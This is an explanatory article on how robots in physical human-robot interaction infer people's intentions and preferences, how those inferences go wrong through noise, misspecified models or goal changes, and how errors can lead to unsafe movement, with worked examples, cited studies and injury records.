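# How robots stay safe when they misread people: errors in inferred intentions and preferences during physical human-robot interaction

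## What does a robot infer about a person, and how can it be wrong?

In physical human-robot interaction, a person and a robot touch, share a load, or move within reach of each other. Examples include a factory arm working across a bench from an assembler, a humanoid holding the other end of a table, and a care robot steadying someone getting out of a chair. Industrial robots traditionally worked behind fences, so they could move without accounting for what people wanted. A robot working beside a person needs some idea of what that person is about to do and how they want the job done. People rarely say either, so the robot acts on a guess, and if the guess is wrong, a heavy machine at close range can hurt someone.

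### Four settings

In a shared workspace, the person and the robot each do their own part of a job and mostly do not touch. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of laying a table, where a robot that cannot anticipate which object the person will take next may get in their way or even injure them. The robot needs to know the person's intention, meaning what they are about to do, such as reaching for a particular object.

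When a robot and a person carry an object together, they are in constant mechanical contact through the load. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025), a review of work on humanoid robots, points out that each partner conveys intent through force, and that a mismatch in intent can make the coupled pair unstable. If a humanoid expects to turn left while its partner walks straight on, it has to keep its balance as well as correct its path.

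A person can also correct a robot arm by pushing it. This physical correction carries information about the person's preference, meaning how they want the task done. In an example from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), an arm carries a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table while someone sits nearby. The arm holds the mug higher than that person likes, so they push it down. The standard controllers of the time did not use the information in such a push. Under impedance control, which makes an arm yield to force like a spring and damper, the arm gives way while the person pushes and then returns to its planned path, so they have to push it again. *TATIC* (2026) describes a newer system, in which a network uses the contact forces of a brief correction to classify what the operator wants at the task level. The network scored 0.904 on a scale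 where 1 is perfect, and the researchers also ran it on hardware in a task where a person and a robot take something apart together.

The fourth setting is bodily assistance, in which a robot feeds someone, pulls a sleeve over their arm, or helps them stand up. The robot may touch the person directly. Cardona and colleagues treat standing up from a chair as a benchmark task because the robot must give enough support but not too much, and time it to the person's movement. People who need this help may also be the least able to step out of the way.

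### Why guess at all?

A robot that infers a person's goal early can work faster than one that waits to see what the person does, even if some of its inferences are wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this in an online experiment, analysing data from 196 people who each worked with a robot avatar to clear a screen of small tasks. Some tasks needed one agent and some needed both at once. A "fixed" robot kept to its first plan until the plan became impossible. A "reactive" robot replanned each time the person arrived at a task. A "predictive" robot inferred where the person was heading and replanned before they arrived. To make the inference hard, the experimenters sent the human avatar along a curved path that started off to one side, so the predictive robot held a wrong belief about the person's goal in about 27% of time steps. It still finished a trial 0.47 seconds faster on average than the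 reactive robot. A version given the person's true goal was 0.69 seconds faster. Participants also preferred working with the predictive robots.

Guessing the person's goal therefore helped, even though the guesses were poor. But the participants only clicked on tasks, so the robot could not touch them, and a wrong guess caused a delay of a fraction of a second. The closest measure of physical danger is how often the person and the robot went for the same single-agent task, which on a real table would mean both reaching for the same object. This happened 14.6% of the time with the reactive robot, 8.6% with the predictive robot, and 1.5% with the robot that knew the goal.

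Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, trained a predictor on recordings of 31 pairs of people carrying a stretcher-like object. A real mobile robot arm then used it to help a person move a storage container around obstacles. In 108 trials, which included two comparison controllers, the predicting robot reduced mean interaction work, a measure of the person's physical effort, by 59.2% compared with a robot that only gave way to force. All six users came from the research group that ran the study, so the reduction may be smaller with strangers.

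People cannot always tell a robot what they want, though asking them would remove much of the guessing. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bricklaying crew that moves indoors to hang drywall when it rains. The mason, wearing hearing protection among heavy machinery, cannot tell the robot to stop mixing mortar, so the robot has to infer the change of task from the drywall screws the mason reaches for.

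### How a robot turns movement into a belief

To make such a guess, a robot needs a human model, which is its rule for how a person behaves given what that person wants. It also needs a hypothesis space, the set of intentions or preferences it can consider. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot in a grocery store, whose hypothesis space holds the locations of the items a shopper might be walking towards. In the coffee mug example, the hypothesis space holds weights θ on features of the robot's motion, such as the mug's tilt and its height above the table. Losey and colleagues score a motion by multiplying each feature by its weight, adding up the results, and subtracting a penalty for any effort the person has to make. The robot's belief is the probability it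 assigns to each member of its hypothesis space.

Much of this research uses the Boltzmann model of human behaviour. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, write it as

P(u | x; β, θ) = exp(β Q(x, u; θ)) / Σ_ũ exp(β Q(x, ũ; θ))

or, leaving out the denominator, P(u | x; β, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(x, u; θ)). Here x is the current state, say the position of the person's hand, and u is the action they take from there, such as a small movement to the left. θ stands for what the person wants, which may be a goal or a set of preference weights. Q(x, u; θ) is the value of taking action u in state x for somebody who wants θ. For a person walking to a spot g, Fisac and colleagues set it to minus the length of the step, minus the distance that remains to g afterwards. The exponential makes better actions exponentially more likely.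 The sum runs over every action ũ the person could have taken, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The remaining parameter, β, sets how sharply the person's choices favor better actions. At β = 0, the model predicts that the person acts at random, and as β grows, it predicts that they almost always pick the best action. Many researchers call β a rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as model confidence, a measure of how well the model currently explains the person. A robot can estimate β while it watches the person.

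Bayes' rule turns each action the robot sees into a new belief:

b′(θ) = P(u | x; β, θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ̃ P(u | x; β, θ̃) b(θ̃)

The prior b(θ) is the probability the robot gave to θ before the movement, and b′(θ) is the probability afterwards. The likelihood P(u | x; β, θ) comes from the human model. The denominator sums the product in the numerator over every θ̃ in the hypothesis space. This method is still in use. Lu and colleagues apply it to goals and β jointly and predict people's paths 125 times a second.

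Suppose a person reaches across a bench that holds two objects, A and B. The robot starts with a 50% belief that the person wants each one. The hand then makes three small movements, each with a likelihood of 0.8 if the person wants A and 0.3 if they want B. (These numbers need not add up to 1, because they are probabilities of the same movement under two different goals.) After one movement, the robot's belief in A is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 73%. After two it is 88%. After three it is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027), or about 95%, which gives the robot good reason to send its own gripper to B.

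### Six ways to be wrong

The robot can be 95% confident and still be wrong, even when nothing is broken. People who want B make a movement like those above 30% of the time, so about 1 in 37 of them will make three in a row and mislead the robot. The human model already allows for this noisy behaviour, and further observations usually correct the mistake. Pushes on a robot arm are noisy too. Someone who presses down to lower the mug may also tilt it, because it is hard to change only one aspect of a seven-jointed arm's motion. A robot that treats the whole push as intentional will learn that the person wanted the tilt. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning.

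The model can also have the right form but a wrong parameter. Suppose each hand movement is a choice between two options, towards A or towards B, and the robot has assumed a β twice as large as it should be. With the correct β, the likelihoods would be about 0.67 and 0.40 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, and the same three movements would justify only 83% confidence in A. The robot is 12 points too confident, at 95%, because it overestimates how precisely people move. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports a similar problem in learning preferences from human feedback, where assuming a β of 10, far above the true value, made the inference poor.

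More observations can correct for noise, but they don't help when the robot's hypothesis space doesn't include what the person wants. Researchers call this misspecification, a term that also covers people who don't behave as the robot's human model predicts. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2020) describes a person who wants a robot to keep cups close to the table, and a robot with no feature for distance to the table. When the person pushes the arm down, the robot can explain the push only by the features it has, so it shifts its belief towards whichever of them fits least badly.

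Keeping careful track of uncertainty does not fix this, because Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses within the hypothesis space. If the bench also holds a third object, C, that the robot does not know about, a person reaching for C might make movements that each have a likelihood of 0.08 under A and 0.03 under B. Both goals explain the movements poorly, yet after three movements the robot's belief in A is again 95%, because only the ratio of the likelihoods counts. The robot of Fisac and colleagues has a similar problem when a person swerves around a coffee spill that is not in its model. A robot can also mistake a missing feature for ordinary noise, as Bobu and colleagues concede, especially when the hypothesis space is rich enough to explain any single push tolerably well.

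A robot may have every goal on its list and still be wrong about how people choose. Offered $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130, people tend to take the $100, though the gamble is worth $104 on average. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people whether they would stop at a yellow light or accelerate through it. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning a rental car late. More chose to stop than to accelerate even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, though stopping was then the worse option on average. A Boltzmann model built on average reward cannot reproduce this preference at any β, because it never makes a worse action more likely than a better one. The closest it gets is β = 0, where every action is equally likely. In a cup-stacking task with a real robot arm, the researchers gave the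 robot a model that included people's aversion to risk. The robot anticipated people's cautious choices and kept out of the way, and people finished sooner than with a robot that used the average-reward model.

A robot can also misread pointing. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to sort screws by picking out one short screw. If the person deliberately chose the longest of the short screws, their choice shows the robot where "short" ends. The robot learns little about that boundary if they picked the screw at random. A robot that assumes the wrong teaching strategy therefore puts the boundary in the wrong place.

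When a person and a robot carry a load together, the robot's mistakes about how people behave put force on the person's arms. One existing rule assumes that the harder a person pulls, the faster they want to go, and sets the robot's speed accordingly. *Intent-Aware Whole-Body Coordination for Human–Humanoid Collaborative Transport* (Song, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instead models the person as someone who pulls to change the motion and eases off once the robot moves as they wish. In this model, a person applying almost no force may want to stand still or may be content to keep walking, and the robot can't tell which from the force at a single instant. A robot using the force-to-speed rule slows down in both cases, so a person who wants to keep walking has to keep pulling. The humanoid in *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) treats a directional push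 as a command and continues the motion by itself. This spares the person effort, but such a rule presumably risks misreading someone who eases off because they want to stop.

People also change goals partway through a task, but most work on inferring goals assumes that they don't. After the three movements on the bench, the odds on A are 19 to 1. If the person then switches to B and makes movements with a likelihood of 0.3 under A and 0.8 under B, a robot that assumes the goal is fixed needs three of them to get back to even odds. Ghose and colleagues tested a change of goal with a real robot in a kitchen. One of the researchers started making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait, putting yogurt into the glass instead of the blender. The group's method checks whether any single goal can still explain the actions it is tracking, and it detected the change quickly. An earlier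 Bayesian filter, which allows for changes of goal but relies on a short history of actions, had trouble recognising the new goal until the final step. With one person and one switch, this is closer to a demonstration than a test, though the new method also did better in simulations over 870 pairs of recipes.

Sometimes the person decides correctly and the robot receives something else. People with severe motor impairments often steer a wheelchair or an assistive arm with a sip-and-puff device, a breath-operated switch that distinguishes hard and soft sips and puffs. Four signals are too few to drive every direction at once, so the user keeps switching between control modes, and a soft puff that comes out hard is a different command. In 2021 Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, separated the action a the person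 wants (move forward), the signal φᵢ they mean to give (a soft puff), and the signal φₘ the device measures (a hard puff). Their system computes

P(a | φₘ) ∝ P(a) Σ_φᵢ P(φₘ | φᵢ) P(φᵢ | a)

P(a) is the probability that the person wants action a at that point in the task. P(φᵢ | a) accounts for people misremembering which signal does what, and P(φₘ | φᵢ) accounts for physical mistakes in producing the signal, including mistakes in breathing. The researchers measured the last two distributions for each user beforehand by showing prompts on a screen and recording the responses. The system intervened only when its inference disagreed with the measured signal and the inference had low uncertainty.

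Ten people then steered a simulated robot along set paths in 360 trials. In a third of the trials they had no help, in a third the system blocked commands it classified as unintended, and in a third it replaced those commands with the ones it inferred the person had intended. Replacement shortened the trials, raised the success rate and lowered the workload that people reported. However, the set paths made the right next action easier to infer than it would be in someone's kitchen. Trials with blocking took longer than trials with no help, probably because of how the controls worked. The three control modes were arranged in a ring, so two switches in the wrong direction led to the same mode as one switch in the right direction. Unaided users could therefore reach the mode they wanted even with wrong commands, while users whose wrong commands were blocked stayed in the same mode until they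 gave the right signal.

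## How does a wrong inference become a dangerous movement?

A wrong inference affects the person through a series of steps. The robot observes the person, updates its belief about their intentions or preferences, turns that belief into a prediction of their motion or into weights for its own motion, plans a path, and moves. If it touches the person, they react, and the robot uses that reaction as its next observation. An error can grow or shrink at each step, and a measure that reduces it at one step sometimes increases it at the next.

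### From observation to belief

The first errors come from the sensors. When a person and a robot slide a heavy object across a floor together, the force sensor at the robot's wrist picks up friction, inertia and the robot's own push along with the person's. *Context-aware collaborative pushing of heavy objects using skeleton-based intention prediction* (2025) argues that the robot cannot isolate the person's force from that reading, and describes a system that predicts the person's intention from their posture instead. Cardona and colleagues also list sensor bias, noise, and contacts that start and stop as sources of error, and suggest filters that take account of what is touching what. A camera's view can also be blocked, which caused the robot to miss an obstacle on its path in a computer-disassembly experiment in *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot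 Collaboration* (2025).

The belief update can then turn poor evidence into near-certainty. Take again the person at the bench who reaches for object C, which the robot does not know about, and suppose each movement of the hand has a likelihood of 0.06 under A and 0.02 under B. (These figures are illustrative, as are the speeds below.) Starting from even odds, the robot's belief in A after three movements is

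0.06³ / (0.06³ + 0.02³) = 27/28, or about 96%.

The robot's belief in A for the person reaching for C is slightly higher than the 95% it reached for somebody whose movements fitted A well, with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.3. Only the probability the robot gave the three movements before it saw them distinguishes the two cases, and the belief leaves that number out. It was about 1 in 4 for the person who fitted A and about 1 in 9,000 for the person reaching for C. Watching the second person for longer increases the error, since after six such movements the belief in A is 99.9%.

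One partial remedy is to assume that people sometimes change their minds. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, tracked a person's wrist 30 times a second during an assembly task. Their robot assumes a 99% chance that the person keeps the same intention from one update to the next, which implies that an intention lasts about 3.3 seconds on average. The remaining 1% goes to the other intentions on the robot's list, so it never rules any of them out entirely. This helps the robot recover when it has chosen the wrong intention from the list, but not when the person's actual intention is missing from it.

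A robot recovers more slowly from a wrong inference when tasks overlap. Ghose and colleagues point out that chopping vegetables suits both a salad and a stew. A cook who switches from one to the other may therefore carry on for some time before doing anything that reveals the switch.

### From belief to movement

A planner uses the robot's belief about the person's goal to decide which space is free. The planner in Fisac and colleagues' system rejects any point on a path where the predicted collision probability is above 1%. Suppose the robot at the bench uses the same rule. After three movements, it still gives B a probability of 3.6%, which can be enough to keep it out of the way of a hand moving to B. After six movements, that probability has fallen to 0.14%, and the rule lets the robot cross that space. The space around C was open almost from the start, because the robot did not consider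 C a possible goal.

Many wrong predictions do no harm because the robot would have chosen the same path anyway. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) gives examples from simulated driving. In one, a car wrongly predicts that parked cars will turn, without causing harm. In another, the car wrongly predicts that a stopped truck will pull away, starts to change lanes, and collides.

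To find the errors that matter, they use regret, which is how much worse an outcome is than the best the robot could have achieved had it known the truth. Measured in the planner's own reward units, the collision with the truck had a regret of 11.4, and an unnecessarily aggressive swerve at an intersection had 11.7, so the collision came out as the lesser mistake. The researchers therefore compare probabilities instead of rewards:

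regret = max_a P(a | h) − P(a_taken | h)

Here h is what the people actually did, and P(a | h) is the probability that the robot's planner would choose action a if it were given h. Better actions are exponentially more likely, as in the Boltzmann model. On this scale the collision scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

If the plan is a bad one, the danger depends on how long the robot keeps following it. Say a hand moving at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s are closing on each other, and the robot holds a wrong belief for 0.3 seconds. The gap shrinks by (1.6 + 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.63 m, which is most of the length of an arm. The hand accounts for 0.48 m of that and the robot for only 0.15 m. Halving the robot's speed would therefore save less than 8 cm of clearance, whereas correcting the belief after 0.1 seconds would save 42 cm. (A slower robot also hits less hard, which is a separate benefit.)

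This conflicts with the filtering that keeps noise out of the belief. Huang and colleagues' robot registers that a person is working at a location only if its belief stays above 0.8 for two seconds, so that it does not react to a hand that is just passing. Two seconds is a very long time at these speeds, but the delay is tolerable because a separate rule steers the gripper away from the person's wrist while the robot waits, wherever the wrist is going. This kind of protection does not depend on the guess about intention, so it still works when the guess is wrong.

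The person can also correct the error if they notice it in time. In the disassembly experiment, the person saw that the arm was about to hit the obstacle and briefly pushed the arm, and the robot planned a detour over the obstacle. But people often can't tell what a robot has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an assistive arm that has inferred, with high confidence, that its user wants a tissue. The most efficient path to the tissue also leads towards a cup, so the user can't tell whether the arm has inferred the right goal, and has to keep watching and steering it. The paper proposes that the arm move in a way that makes its inferred goal obvious while still making progress towards it.

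### A path through space the person is about to enter

A wrong inference leads most directly to injury when a robot moves into a space because it confidently predicts that the person will be elsewhere. Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking through a room and replayed the recordings to a simulated drone. When the walkers swerved around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, a drone with β fixed at 10 kept to its course and came dangerously close to them. Surprisingly, a drone with β fixed at 0.05, which gave its predictions very little weight, also came closer than one that adjusted β as it went. In another test, the people walked to a goal that was missing from the drone's list, and all three drones kept about the same minimum distance. Whether a missing goal brings the robot closer to the person therefore depends on where the robot is going.

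Nakamura and colleagues observed an actual collision with a small wheeled robot. The robot was supposed to drive to a goal, or to a backup location if a pedestrian was going to be in the way. In one run, it wrongly predicted that the person would walk straight ahead, but it reached its goal without trouble. In another, it wrongly predicted that the person would block its goal, drove straight ahead, and hit the person, who had also walked straight ahead. The planner produced six steps at a time and the robot carried out two per second, so each plan covered three seconds of movement.

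In Huang and colleagues' assembly task, a wrong inference switches off the behaviour that protects the person. The person lines up pairs of connectors and the robot presses them together. If a pair fails to join, the person reaches for the robot's gripper and guides it by hand. The robot normally keeps away from the person's wrist, but it starts moving towards the wrist once its estimated probability that the person wants to guide it has stayed above 90% for half a second. A hand passing close to the gripper on its way to another part can trigger this approach, as can a person who reaches out thinking a pair has failed and then sees that it hasn't.

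The robot has a check for these mistakes. If its estimated probability that the hand is going somewhere else stays above 80% for more than a second, it goes back to keeping its distance. At the illustrative speed of 0.5 m/s, it could travel half a metre towards the person in that second. The real robot ran at 30% of its maximum speed, and its movements during these false alarms were shorter than when people did want to guide it. A shorter check would reduce how far the robot moves towards the person, but would presumably also make it abandon some people who did want its help.

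### A wrong preference

A wrong prediction about where a hand is going usually stops mattering once the hand arrives. A wrongly inferred preference lasts longer, because a robot that learns from physical corrections, like the one Losey and colleagues designed, applies what it has learned for the rest of the task. In an example from Carnegie Mellon University's Intent Lab, a push meant to lower a coffee mug can teach the robot to tilt it, so that the robot carries mugs at an angle and spills the coffee. The push itself is brief and harmless, but the spill comes later, perhaps when the arm is passing over somebody's lap.

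Bobu and colleagues produced the opposite mistake in their experiments. Their robot arm picked up a cup at the wrong angle, and people twisted it upright. The robot had no feature for the cup's angle, but each twist also moved the cup slightly nearer to the table or further from it. A robot that learns from every push therefore changes how much weight it gives to the cup's distance from the table, even though nobody asked it to. In their demonstration, this made the arm's path oscillate. In a study with 12 people, such a robot had significantly higher regret than one that discounted pushes it could not explain. People also had to correct the unwanted changes, and the robot could misinterpret those corrections too.

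A wrongly inferred preference sometimes produces the right behaviour for a while. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies. Distance from the body was another feature the robot lacked. Some of the paths people chose also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and from those the robot inferred, with high confidence, that people cared about the laptop. With the laptop in place, the robot would probably keep the coffee off the person as well. If someone moved the laptop, nothing the robot had learned would keep the coffee away from the person.

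### Help towards the wrong goal

When a robot shares control with a person, a wrong guess about their goal means that it works against them. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, tested this with 18 people who used a joystick to steer an arm towards an object. The object stood behind and between two others. In one condition the robot's list of possible goals contained only the two in front, so it could never infer the right one. It calculated its confidence in each listed object g as

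c(g) = 0.3 (u_h · u_g) + 0.7 e^(−d(g))

where u_h is the user's joystick command, u_g is a step of length 1 towards the object, and d(g) is the distance to it. The first term measures how far the user's command agrees with going to g, and the second grows as the arm gets closer.

The formula helps to explain why resisting did so little. Suppose the true target lies 30 degrees to one side of a listed object. A full joystick command towards the target then adds 0.3 × cos 30°, or about 0.26, to the robot's confidence in the listed object, out of a possible 0.3. The user's attempt to steer away from that object therefore makes the robot more confident that the user wants it. Moving forward also brings the arm closer to both listed objects, which raises the robot's confidence further.

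The robot then blended the two commands, giving its own a share that rose with its confidence up to a limit of 0.8, where it counted four times as much as the user's. As the arm went back and forth between the two wrong objects, one participant said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" People rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 1.6 when they steered without help, and none preferred this robot. They could still reach the target, which Belsare and colleagues attribute to the limit on the robot's share. A version that built its list of objects from a camera on the arm was much faster and took less effort. The arm moved at only 5 cm per second and nobody was touching it, so the error wasted people's time and irritated them.

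A robot can leave the person with even less control than this. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020), what a joystick input does depends on the robot's belief about the user's goal. While the robot is unsure which coffee cup the user wants, the input selects a cup. Once the robot is confident, the same input only adjusts how the arm approaches the cup it has settled on. Simulated users who started towards one cup and then changed their minds could not switch, because no input led to the other cup any more. They could switch after the training was changed to encourage the system to keep inputs that could alter its belief.

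The robot also has to recognise a person's push as resistance. If it is sliding a heavy object the wrong way and the person holds the object back, the wrist sensor would register something much like extra friction. Light contact is ambiguous too. The assembly robot of Huang and colleagues takes a force below 3 newtons for more than a second and a half to mean that the person has let go, and immediately presses down on the parts. This could surprise somebody still resting a hand lightly on the gripper.

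A person is least able to resist a robot they are wearing. A powered artificial leg has to infer whether its wearer is about to walk on level ground, climb a ramp or go down stairs, and it changes how the joint moves to match. The 2015 review *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* warns that a wrong or late decision can cause a catastrophic loss of balance, particularly between very different movements such as level walking and going down stairs. Level walking and climbing a ramp are similar enough that confusing them often matters little. The 2021 review *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses* reports that these systems confuse ramps and level ground most often. It cites experiments with powered knees in which some errors did not disturb people's stability at all. The effect of an error depended on when in the step it came and how much it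 changed the mechanical work done at the knee.

Even rare errors add up. A bionic leg that misjudged 2% of 5,000 daily steps would make 100 mistakes a day. *Intuitive and versatile bionic legs* (2024) argues that everyday use needs near-perfect classification, partly because wearers find the errors hard to understand and so can't easily compensate for them.

### What injury records show

The recorded injuries look different from these experiments. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, briefly summarizes cases from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In March 2018, according to *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a 63-year-old worker went into a robotic cell to adjust a sensor, then had the operator restart the equipment to check the repair. The worker watched two cycles without incident and entered one robot's area during the third.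 The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a fixture.

Four more of the register's cases also involve repairs or adjustments:

- *Employee Is Injured When Pinned By Gantry Robot* (2017): a worker entered a cell to adjust guide rails, and the robot pinned them against a conveyor.
- *Employee's Finger Is Amputated During Maintenance On Robot* (2018): a drive belt and pulley caught a worker's finger.
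- *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* (2019): a worker troubleshooting a laser went inside the machine and closed the interlocked door.
- *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* (2021): a worker was working on one automated vehicle when a second drove its forks into his leg.

The exception is *Employee Amputates Finger While Loading Robotic Weld Fixture* (2021), in which a worker lost a finger during routine loading. The station had no light curtain, a sensor that detects a hand crossing a line.

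Nothing in these summaries suggests that the machine was inferring what the worker wanted. In most, it seems to have continued its cycle while somebody was in the way. The wider figures are also about factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured operators, 355 of them in manufacturing. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (2026) cites analyses of OSHA data in which severe finger injuries were common with stationary robots, often because the robot pinched or pinned the worker.

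One news query and one query of PubMed, a database of medical research, turned up no injury that anyone had traced to a robot misreading a person's intention. Two queries could easily have missed a case. Such a case would also be hard to recognise in the OSHA summaries, which are only a few sentences long and don't cover what the robot's software had predicted. The absence of injuries may mostly reflect how few people work with these robots outside a laboratory. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that researchers usually test collaborative robots in simplified conditions, and that nobody has verified how well the robots cope with noisy sensors and unpredictable human movement.

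## How much does an error in the human model distort the inferred preference?

No human model describes people exactly, so a robot that learns preferences always relies on a model that is slightly wrong. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preference, researchers can make robots more reliable by improving the model step by step. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred preference, but that they cause only small ones under an assumption about how people's behaviour depends on what they want.

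### Measuring the two errors

The robot in their analysis does not keep a belief over many possible preferences. It picks the single set of weights that makes the recorded actions most probable, a method called maximum likelihood:

θ̂ = argmax_θ (1/n) Σ_t log P_model(u_t | x_t; θ)

Here u_t is the action the person took in state x_t, n is the number of recorded actions, and P_model is the robot's human model, usually the Boltzmann model. The person follows a different rule, P_true, with true weights θ*. The inference error is ‖θ̂ − θ*‖², the squared distance between the inferred weights and the true ones.

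Hong and colleagues measure the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(P_true / P_model) over the actions the person takes. It is zero when the model's action probabilities match the person's. If a person moves left 80% of the time and the model predicts 65%, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.35), or about 0.05. The worst-case divergence is the largest value in any state and for any θ, so a model with a small one is close to the person even in situations that never come up. The weighted divergence uses only the true θ* and averages over the states the person visits.

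### How a tiny model error can ruin the inference

Theorem 2 of the paper shows that even a tiny worst-case divergence does not guarantee a good inference. For any task with continuous actions, any human model, any set of recorded actions, and any limit on the divergence, some possible person stays within that limit but has a preference the robot gets badly wrong. The theorem's lower bound on the squared error is half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate θ, which is a little too strong. If θ lies between 0 and 1 and the robot infers 0.5, the truth is at most 0.5 away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. The proof establishes a bound of about a quarter in general, which is still a very large error.

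The proof builds this person by changing the robot's human model in a few tiny places. In Hong and colleagues' example, the person chooses a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ), which favours low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when θ is near 1. The person behaves as the model predicts unless θ is below 0.001, in which case they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around 1. When the robot sees the person choose 1, it infers that θ is near 1, but the true θ can be almost 0. Because the interval is so narrow, the divergence between the model and the person's behaviour stays small.

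Such a person is unlikely to exist, because their bias has to affect exactly the recorded actions and disappear for actions that differ only slightly. The recorded data would also be rare. For the divergence in this example to stay below 0.01, the person can choose a number inside the interval only about once in 2,000 tries, even though no number outside it has a higher probability density.

### When the error stays in proportion

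Theorem 3 gives the reassuring result:

expected ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × weighted divergence

It requires both P_true and P_model to be strongly log-concave in θ with constant c. This means the log-probability of each action, plotted against θ, curves downwards at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)θ².

The bound is easiest to derive when there is enough data to ignore sampling noise. The robot chose θ̂ because its model fits the data best there. Given the curvature, the fit at θ* is worse by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖². No model can predict a person's actions better, on average, than the rule that produces them, so the difference in fit is at most the divergence between P_true and P_model at θ*. Rearranging gives the bound. This argument requires log-concavity only of the robot's own model, which its designers can check.

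With a divergence of 0.05 and c = 0.5, the expected squared error is at most 0.2. If θ̂ and θ* both have length 1, a squared error of 0.2 puts them about 26 degrees apart. With c = 0.05, the bound rises to 2, which allows a right angle between them, so the inferred preference could be unrelated to the real one.

In a simple Boltzmann model, c depends on how one-sided people's choices are. If β is 1, θ is a single weight, and the two options differ by one unit of the feature, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the options. The curvature is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.05 when a person chooses the same option 95% of the time. A person who nearly always makes the same choice shows which option they prefer, but not how strongly. Since c has to hold for every θ the robot considers, the most one-sided case determines its value.

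The assumption also fails in some simple tasks. It requires that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises does not become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where moving up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A robot that sees the person move up can't tell a very low θ from a very high one, and a small error in its model could determine which one it infers.

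The paper also derives upper bounds on the divergence itself for two common biases: a mistaken idea of how the world responds to one's actions, and short-sightedness. Both bounds grow in proportion to the bias, but their constants are enormous. For the first bias, the multiplier is 2|A|R/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. With the five actions, reward of 3 and γ of 0.98 from the paper's grid experiments, the multiplier is 75,000. If the person's transition probabilities are off by 0.01, the bound is 750, which is too loose to be a useful guarantee.

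The experiments are more informative. Simulated people moved through three grids of 8 by 4 squares toward a goal worth θ = 3. They could stop at a waypoint worth 1 and had to avoid lava. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. The robot estimated θ by choosing among 64 values between 1 and 4. Its error rose at most in proportion to the divergence, and small divergences came with small errors.

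The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Here θ was the pad's horizontal position, from 0 to 1, and the robot used 10,000 observations for each inference. Some simulated pilots misjudged their thrusters, and others had not finished learning to fly. Ten real people also played a version of the game, and they tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and mixed more and more of it into the robot's human model. The inference error fell as the model got closer to the players' behavior, and the researchers saw no sign that a small model error caused a terrible inference.

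This is encouraging, but θ was a single number in every experiment, whereas a robot arm may have to learn several weights at once. Pooling the ten players also removed the individual differences that a robot working with one person would have to deal with.

### Errors that more data cannot fix

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached harsher conclusions. They assumed unlimited data and asked whether the robot would rank every possible way of behaving in the same order as the person. If the robot assumes people are perfectly optimal, any error in that assumption can change the ranking. If it uses the Boltzmann model, a wrong β doesn't change the ranking, because doubling β just halves the inferred weights. (This doesn't hold if part of the reward is fixed, like the effort penalty that Losey and colleagues use.) A wrong β made the robot at the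 bench 12 points too confident, but that robot had seen only three movements, which is far from unlimited data.

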